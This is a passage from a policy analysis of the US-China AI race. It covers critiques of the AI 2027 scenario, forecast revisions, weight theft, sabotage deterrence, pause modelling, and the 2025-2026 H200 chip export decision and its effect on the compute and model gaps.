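AI 2027 doubts that China could make up for fewer chips with more researchers, because good ideas leak between laboratories anyway and researchers can't test ideas without compute. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference.

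Their own figures suggest otherwise. If a thousandfold increase gives a 25-fold speed-up, and returns follow a single power law, the exponent is ln 25 / ln 1000, or about 0.47. Four times the talent would then multiply the speed by 4^0.47, or about 1.9. That is not negligible when the American project has at most twice the compute. The authors' argument is stronger once AI does the research, because chips then determine how many researchers each side has.

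They also accept that the argument won't hold if AI doesn't take over AI research until the 2030s. In that case, they think China will be in a strong position, with more of its own chips and plenty of electricity.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Until this autumn, events ran behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both ways. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. By April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

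On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

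The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

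Much depends on METR's uncertain estimate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard METR assumed the test questions were. At 1.1 and the same 80% share, AI would have added only 8% to the pace. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. But these methods rely on the same recent speed-up or on companies' own reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

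### Experiments and ceilings

For a laboratory to work 25 times as fast, the delays it can't shorten must take up no more than 4% of the time its research takes today. If they take up 20%, the laboratory can work at most 5 times as fast, however clever its AI is. Large training runs last for weeks or months, and planning an experiment better doesn't make the chips calculate faster. AI systems doing the research could save time by choosing experiments well or learning more from small ones, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

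*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's authors, answers that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that these efficiency gains account for about half of AI's progress since 2020. This is a fair reply to the claim that progress must stop when compute stops growing. But researchers made those gains while their compute was growing several-fold a year, so the record is a poor guide to how quickly they could improve algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

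The improvements could also run out. In the authors' example, a field has five to ten years of human-speed progress left, and AI multiplies the pace by 100. AI would make that progress in 18 to 37 days and then slow down. If the follower can reach the same ceiling by the same route, the leader's huge advantage lasts only about as long as the original lag. DeepCent would reach the ceiling six months after OpenBrain. The length of the lead would matter only if OpenBrain could do something irreversible in that time.

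### Stolen weights

In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027 instead of waiting to catch up. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it would take a thief about six hours over a one-gigabit connection, but 26 days over a ten-megabit one. A laboratory can therefore partly protect itself by restricting how much data leaves its servers, although this won't stop an employee with a storage drive.

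*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's security in early 2026 at the second of RAND's five levels, far too weak to stop a determined government. It projects that stealing the company's model at that stage would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. Lifland and colleagues now say that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

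A theft would cut China's lag to roughly the age of the stolen model. The lag would then start growing again, since the American company would have newer models on the way and more chips to run AI systems that do research. So if theft is likely, a six-month lead in models depends partly on American security and could disappear overnight. The lead in compute would remain, because a thief can't copy a data centre. A country short of chips would gain less from a stolen training recipe than from stolen weights, since it would still have to train the model.

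### From ability to force

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the scenario's account of how AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AI's impact therefore depends on diffusion, as in Ding's theory, and a six-month lead at the frontier makes little difference to a process that takes decades.

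They also doubt that more intelligence automatically brings more power. They don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, for example, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

The argument about slow adoption, like Ding's theory, fits AI research poorly, so it is a weaker objection to the early steps of the scenario than to the last one. In that last step, a government that wanted to dominate the world with superintelligence would need to change how factories, soldiers and officials work.

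The leader has to build what its AI designs before the rival's AI catches up. Suppose the leader needs 18 months to build a new AI-designed weapon, and its rival is six months behind in AI. After six months, the rival has an AI as good as the one that designed the weapon. It then has 12 months to design a defence or build the same weapon, possibly before the leader does. By CSIS's count, China has more than five times as many factory robots as the United States, so a surge in AI-designed machines could favour China even if it trails in AI.

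China also has nuclear missiles, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers. To dictate terms, an American government would have to be confident of finding or disabling nearly all of them at once, and it couldn't rehearse the attack. A superintelligent planner might find a way that no human has thought of. But a decisive advantage within six months would probably have to come through software, for instance by breaking into the rival's command networks, power grid or AI laboratories, because new models can be put to use fastest there, as the military case showed.

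Another common objection is that AI leads don't last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that giving up safety rules for such a brief advantage makes no sense. Such percentages exaggerate how close two countries are, for the reasons given in the earlier cases. AI 2027 agrees that the lead is short, but disagrees with Abiri about how much a country could do with it.

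### Sabotage

The follower can also act before the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres if those failed. Because each side can do this to the other, the three expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

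On this view, a country that pulls ahead makes itself a target. The outcome depends on whether its rival can notice a dangerous project, decide to act and disrupt it before it succeeds. Even without good AI models, a rival could do this with spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles, and China has all three.

Deterrence of this kind would be less dependable than nuclear deterrence. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a breakthrough in algorithms may go unnoticed outside the data centre. A government would have to decide how close to superintelligence is too close, and it could easily attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. The project's owner could also keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so that an attack would only cause a delay. But a delay may be all the follower wants, since disrupting six months of training is enough to erase a six-month lead.

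A follower could also attack the supply of chips. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage. The harm to American laboratories would depend on whether they still needed a steady flow of new chips or already had enough to finish their work.

### A lead as time to pause

Americans who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China can also use a lead to pause development and work on safety. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a leader could pause before the follower overtook it. The pause can usually be longer than the lag, because a follower gets some of its progress from the leader.

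In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower advances each month by a fixed amount a from its own research, plus a share δ of the remaining gap G, which it closes by learning from the leader. Gan calls the second part diffusion, meaning the spread of methods between laboratories (elsewhere in these cases, the word refers to everyday use). When the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it approaches. It draws level after

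T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. If the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its initial progress from diffusion, T is about 12 months. With no diffusion at all, it would be six.

The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up as models improve and compute grows, the answer is 81%. Nobody has measured the real share, and it changes the result a great deal:

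| Follower six months behind | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 |
| 61% comes from diffusion | 9.1 |
| 41% comes from diffusion | 7.6 |
| No diffusion; its own research keeps pace | 6.0 |
| No diffusion; as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |

Making copying harder slows the follower if its own research stays as it was. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the baseline from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The first four rows don't imply that the leader should help its rival copy, because they describe followers that start at the same speed, so those that copy less must be better at their own research. The equation expresses the question that tilmanr and Schaeffer asked about the homegrown and American-derived parts of Chinese capability.

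In Gan's scenario, a leader that uses its entire 12-month lead for safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. These probabilities come from deliberately pessimistic inputs, and the size of the cut depends on an assumption that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%.

Both countries could pause together instead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Frontier development would stop in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. In Gan's model, a country that cheats later in a pause can advance faster, because both countries keep adding chips while their models, and the gap between them, stay the same. A follower that started cheating when the pause began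 would need 12 months to overtake the leader secretly, compared with 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

As the time to react gets shorter, the inspectors have to catch cheating sooner, which costs more. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, both governments would find the deal worthwhile until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that limit to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any deal. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to month 10.9. These dates aren't forecasts, but anyone negotiating such a pause would learn more from counting chips than from comparing the models' scores.

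### Eight worlds, and the gap to watch in each

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government, tried to sort out these disagreements in an essay for Foreign Affairs early in 2026. The essay, which Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints, asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged" (powerful but uneven, with limits), whether rivals can easily copy advances, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman suggest policies for each. The last column below is an inference from those policies:

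| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Gap to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Frontier models, including unreleased ones, and compute |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | The frontier lead, as time for safety work |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Forward-looking lag in dangerous skills |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | The brief frontier lead, then diffusion and robotics |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Compute, diffusion and military integration |
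| 6 | No | Hard | No | Diffusion at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Diffusion abroad and military integration |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Diffusion abroad |

AI 2027 is close to World 1, except that China steals a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's view belongs somewhere in the bottom half. Scientific output doesn't rank first in any of the worlds, though Sullivan and Feldman treat basic research as necessary for the United States in most of them.

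Real conditions don't fit neatly into one row. In late 2026 Chinese companies could match a released American model within months, but they couldn't match American compute. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this, noting that models may be easy to copy when the hardware behind them isn't. The answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so Worlds 2 and 4 might not last long.

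They advise picking the most likely world, judging each policy by it, and then hedging against the most dangerous worlds. This is sensible, and it means a strategist who thinks World 1 is unlikely should still monitor unreleased models. But they don't say how much to devote to a world with, say, a 10% chance, so two people could fill in the table identically and still disagree about that.

### What Chinese leaders and laboratories believe about AGI

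The third question, whether China is racing, is partly about what its government believes. A government that expects AGI soon and thinks it will be decisive should behave differently from one that sees AI as better industrial machinery.

Many American analysts think China's leaders are in the second group. CSIS describes a Chinese strategy of narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, based on the belief that models built for specific commercial needs will bring returns sooner than frontier models. It cites Schmidt and Selina Xu, who argue that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. (Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, so he evidently takes superintelligence seriously too.) Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and the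 AI Plus plan sets its numerical targets for devices and agents.

There is also evidence for the other reading, most of it from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Such statements help attract researchers and investors, as they do in California, but DeepSeek had little need of outside money at the time. The Politburo also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, though the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

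The two readings are compatible if companies and the state want different things. It is also possible that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously but lack the resources to bet on it. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to emphasise applications whatever its leaders expect, so the AI Plus plan is weaker evidence of Chinese leaders' beliefs than it would be if China had ample compute.

Press coverage gives little indication of what the Politburo thinks. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes an article that appeared within a day of the scenario's release and left out everything about China. The omission might reflect censorship, caution or an editor's taste, none of which would reveal the Politburo's views.

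Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence than speeches. In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits to the race by merging the best researchers into one project and sending over 80% of new chips to a single site. A ban on publishing the weights of the best Chinese models would be another sign, and much easier for outsiders to see. In November 2026 Moonshot was still free to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest public model, for anyone to download, including Americans. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide the century would be unlikely to allow that, unless it thought Americans had nothing to gain from a model weaker than their own.

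## The H200 export decision: one policy judged by each gap

The American government hasn't consistently acted as if a few months' lead would decide the century. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better AI chip than any Chinese company made at the time. The decision could affect all five gaps, but by different amounts and after different delays, so whether it was a mistake depends on which gap the critic has in mind.

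### From the announcement to the halt

The H200, released in 2024, is one generation behind Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. It calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. In July 2025, Trump had allowed sales of a much weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December he announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200 and that the government would take 25%, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

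The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, put this into law on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips below a limit on memory speed and below 21,000 in "total processing performance", which is trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores about 15,800, and Nvidia's B300, the best Blackwell chip, scores about 60,000.

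An exporter has to certify that:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to users in the United States;
- the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- the chips won't go to military users, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.

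Because the H200s are made in Taiwan, they have to pass through the United States on their way to China so the US government can collect its 25% as a tariff.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was reluctant to let them in. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the licensing office, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" by mid-July (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American reluctance wasn't the cause. ByteDance and Tencent received some chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under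 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China under licence (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

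The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

On 3 December Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had obeyed the export rules. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised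 a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How sales change the compute gap

The most detailed calculations come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the sales. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026:

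| Scenario for 2026 | Calculating in 8-bit numbers | Calculating in 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, lowest Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, highest Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The report's summary gives 1.2 instead of 1.3. The American advantage is larger for 4-bit calculations, which Blackwell chips support and H200s don't, though developers still mostly trained in 8 or 16 bits when the report came out.

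The table makes the sales look worse than they would be, because the two rows with sales also include smuggled Blackwells and the row without sales doesn't. Smuggling greatly affects these estimates. An earlier report, Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), used a single performance measure and put the American advantage at 31 to one without sales or smuggling. Even without legal sales, the advantage fell to 11.7 to one if smugglers took 4% of American chips.

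That report states its assumptions, so readers can try other numbers. It assumes that American companies make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that three quarters of those not sold to China stay in the United States, and that China makes the equivalent of 167,000. China's output is then just under 4% of Nvidia's share of the American output, close to Epoch AI's more recent estimate for Huawei alone. By the official performance measure, an H200 is worth about 0.26 of a B300.

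The next table applies these assumptions to several volumes of H200 sales and holds American supply constant. The last column uses the estimates from the DeepSeek case, in which the United States has 14.4 million H100 equivalents and China can use 2.8 million.

| H200s delivered | Advantage in 2026 chips, no smuggling | Advantage in 2026 chips, 4% smuggled | Advantage in all usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
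| None | 31 | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| 90,000 (about one quarter's sales) | 27 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 million (about the most the rule allows) | 12 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 million (about what Chinese firms ordered) | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

Selling a million chips would cut the American advantage from 31 to 12 counting only one year's new chips, or from 5.1 to 3.8 counting everything each country can use. Both comparisons could be right, so people can make the sales sound more or less dangerous by choosing which one to cite. The sales Nvidia has reported make almost no difference to either, unless the Hong Kong stockpile also enters the mainland.

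The figures for orders and the legal maximum come from Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The paper found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s already in Nvidia's warehouses would leave fewer chips for the United States, since American customers had mostly moved on to Blackwells. The evidence is strong for newly made H200s, because they need the same scarce memory and factory capacity as better chips. Every 100,000 of them could delay about 75,000 Blackwells, and the United States would then lose up to 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March, so this objection applies to roughly a quarter of the chips it had available by then.

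### Days or months for the models

Adding 90,000 H200s would increase Chinese companies' compute by 3%. If the chips were spread evenly across everything the companies do with AI, and effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the rate used in the DeepSeek case, this would shorten the lag by less than a week. A million H200s would increase compute by 36% and shorten the lag by about a month and a half.

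Companies wouldn't spread the H200s evenly across all uses, however. Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Suppose a fifth of China's usable compute now goes to developing frontier models. Adding 200,000 chips to that fifth would increase it by 36%, the same percentage by which a million chips would increase the total. A small shipment reserved for training could therefore shorten the lag as much as a million chips spread across all uses.

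Which company gets the H200s matters even more. A laboratory with only 4,000 H100s for its main training runs, about what Moonshot needed for Kimi K2 Thinking over a month, would have 3.5 times as much compute if it received 10,000 H200s. That is worth about six months, although the laboratory would also need good data and enough compute for experiments. The companies known to have received H200s are large and probably had many more chips already, so they gained much less.

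The chips also need time to take effect. If a company takes two months to install them, three to train a model and two to test it, chips delivered in August 2026 first affect a public model in March 2027. By then the advantage from a single shipment has started to shrink. If China's other compute doubles in a year, a million H200s add 18% to it instead of 36%, and the gain falls from a month and a half to about 24 days.

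Age alone won't make the H200 useless quickly. Developers have typically trained frontier models on a generation of chips for about four years. The Institute for Progress calculates that a training cluster of H200s costs only about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and a Chinese company that can't get B300s would gladly pay the difference.

### Running models, and relying on Nvidia

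H200s could do more for everyday use of AI than for frontier models, because running a model depends heavily on memory speed. The H200's memory is 50% faster than the Huawei Ascend 910C's. A million H200s would let Chinese companies serve many more users, or run agents for longer, within weeks of installing them.

Beijing has so far prevented most of this. It wants companies to use the H200s for training and run their models on Chinese processors. The chips in Hong Kong can't easily serve users from there either. 600,000 H200s would draw about 765 megawatts before cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says that Hong Kong can't power the chips that have to stay there.

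Diffusion also includes whose technology people build on. In the January announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler justified the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But Chinese companies already relied on American chips. In ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supplied only about a third of the compute China could use. A million H200s would raise the foreign share from 68% to 76%, a modest gain in influence for a large transfer of computing power.

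A less powerful product may do more for that aim. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices, almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to October.

### Soldiers and scientists

For the Chinese army, the number of chips matters less than how it would use them. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s for modelling infrared signatures could manage with smuggled ones, and an inspector could easily miss sixteen chips in a legal shipment. Drones and torpedoes need small, low-power chips, so H200 sales wouldn't directly affect them.

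Thousands of H200s would help the Chinese army with tasks where running more copies of a model gets more done, such as sorting intercepted messages, searching software for flaws and simulating battles. The January rule bans military use, but American officials would find it hard to check who rents time in a Beijing data centre. They also can't stop the army from downloading an open-weight model that a civilian company trained on legally bought H200s. This indirect route probably matters more than diverted chips, and the army can use it as soon as the model is released.

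The sales have done little for university scientists. The American licences went to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Other researchers can still buy a few cards, but at high prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university purchase from October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. That is about $60,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, more than twice the reported price for large Chinese customers. Two cards are enough for many experiments in chemistry or biology, but not for anything on the scale of OpenAI's 10,000-agent effort on Navier–Stokes. If Beijing wanted the chips to advance science, it could reserve some for shared university clusters, and the first papers might follow within a year.

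### The case for selling

Huawei needs demanding customers to pay for new designs and find faults in its software, and Nvidia's sales to China take some of that business away. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research into the next generation of chips and keep leading Chinese AI companies on American technology. ITIF objects to the 25% charge because it works against these aims, and says that cutting off Nvidia's sales only speeds up China's progress in chips.

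Supporters can also point to the black market. In October, sellers were offering Chinese buyers eight-chip H200 servers for more than 6 million yuan, three times the price a year earlier, and banned Blackwell servers were available too. Unlike these sales, legal ones come with laboratory tests and rules about remote users.

This argument concerns China's own chip production over perhaps five to ten years. The United States would accept a smaller lead in compute now in exchange for a weaker Huawei later. That trade makes most sense if AI progresses gradually and no country gains a permanent advantage in the next few years.

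### The case against selling

Opponents of the exports argue that chips are China's scarcest input, since it already has engineers, electricity and good training methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that compute has compounding returns, because more chips mean better products, which bring in more revenue for research. It considers the number of chips more important than the type, and would worry much more about several million H200s than about a few hundred thousand.

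They also doubt that the sales hurt Huawei. Even if Huawei makes 4 million AI chips in 2027, it will produce only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's total without taking customers from Huawei. If Washington cancels a licence, it can't take back the chips already running in Chinese data centres.

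Opponents mainly worry about compute and frontier models over the next one to three years. Their argument is strongest for someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, because even a month and a half could matter. It is weaker for someone who expects AI to spread over decades, since today's H200s will have worn out long before the outcome is clear.

### Which disagreements are about facts

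Much of the dispute concerns whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's output. If capacity is the limit, selling H200s to China can't slow Huawei this year, though lost profits might still slow it later. The evidence favours opponents of the sales for now, because Huawei says it can't keep up with demand.

The effect on smuggling is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer. Legal chips could replace smuggled ones, or companies could buy both. The high prices in October suggest that small legal deliveries hadn't satisfied demand, but they don't show what effect a million chips would have.

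Neither side predicted Beijing's behaviour well. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, and it had earlier thought that Chinese limits on Nvidia's chips would be short-lived. The companies ordered them, but the government held back most of the chips. Supporters wanted the sales to keep China on American technology, and Beijing limited the imports largely to avoid relying on it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China between people who want to buy the best chips to speed up AI and people who put self-reliance first. So far Beijing has let in some chips for training while protecting the market for Chinese ones, which gives the American supporters little of what they wanted.

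How to weigh the next two years against the next ten depends on beliefs about AGI, so more data won't settle it. Two people could accept every number in this case and still disagree about the licences.

### A procedure for the next decision

An official can avoid much of this confusion by writing down five things before approving or refusing a policy. The table does this for two aims that people have mixed together in the H200 debate:

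| Step | Keep Chinese models behind until 2029 | Slow China's chip industry until 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the aim | More time before China reaches dangerous or decisive abilities | Lasting Chinese dependence on American chips |
| 2. Choose the gap | Frontier models, including unreleased ones | Compute, especially chips made in China |
| 3. Choose the unit | Months of forward-looking lag | Chinese chipmakers' yearly output in H100 equivalents |
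| 4. State the delay | About seven months from delivery to a public model | Several years, because factories take that long to build |
| 5. Say what would change the decision | Allow sales if the permitted volume would shorten the lag by less than an agreed limit, such as two weeks | Stop sales if Chinese output grows as fast as forecast without them |

The two-week limit is only an example, but an official has to choose a limit in advance, or any result can seem to confirm the policy. With a two-week limit and the even spread assumed earlier, the official could allow about 290,000 H200s, but far fewer if they all went to one laboratory's training runs. Supporters would need to publish a forecast of Huawei's output without American sales. Otherwise they could credit the sales with any slowdown and say that any growth would have been faster without them.

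The same steps apply to the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. It presumably aims to slow Chinese model development, so the relevant gap is frontier capability, measured in months. If the rule takes full effect and Moonshot's next major model still arrives after the usual six months, American officials should conclude that rented chips mattered less than Moonshot had expected, or that the company has found replacements.
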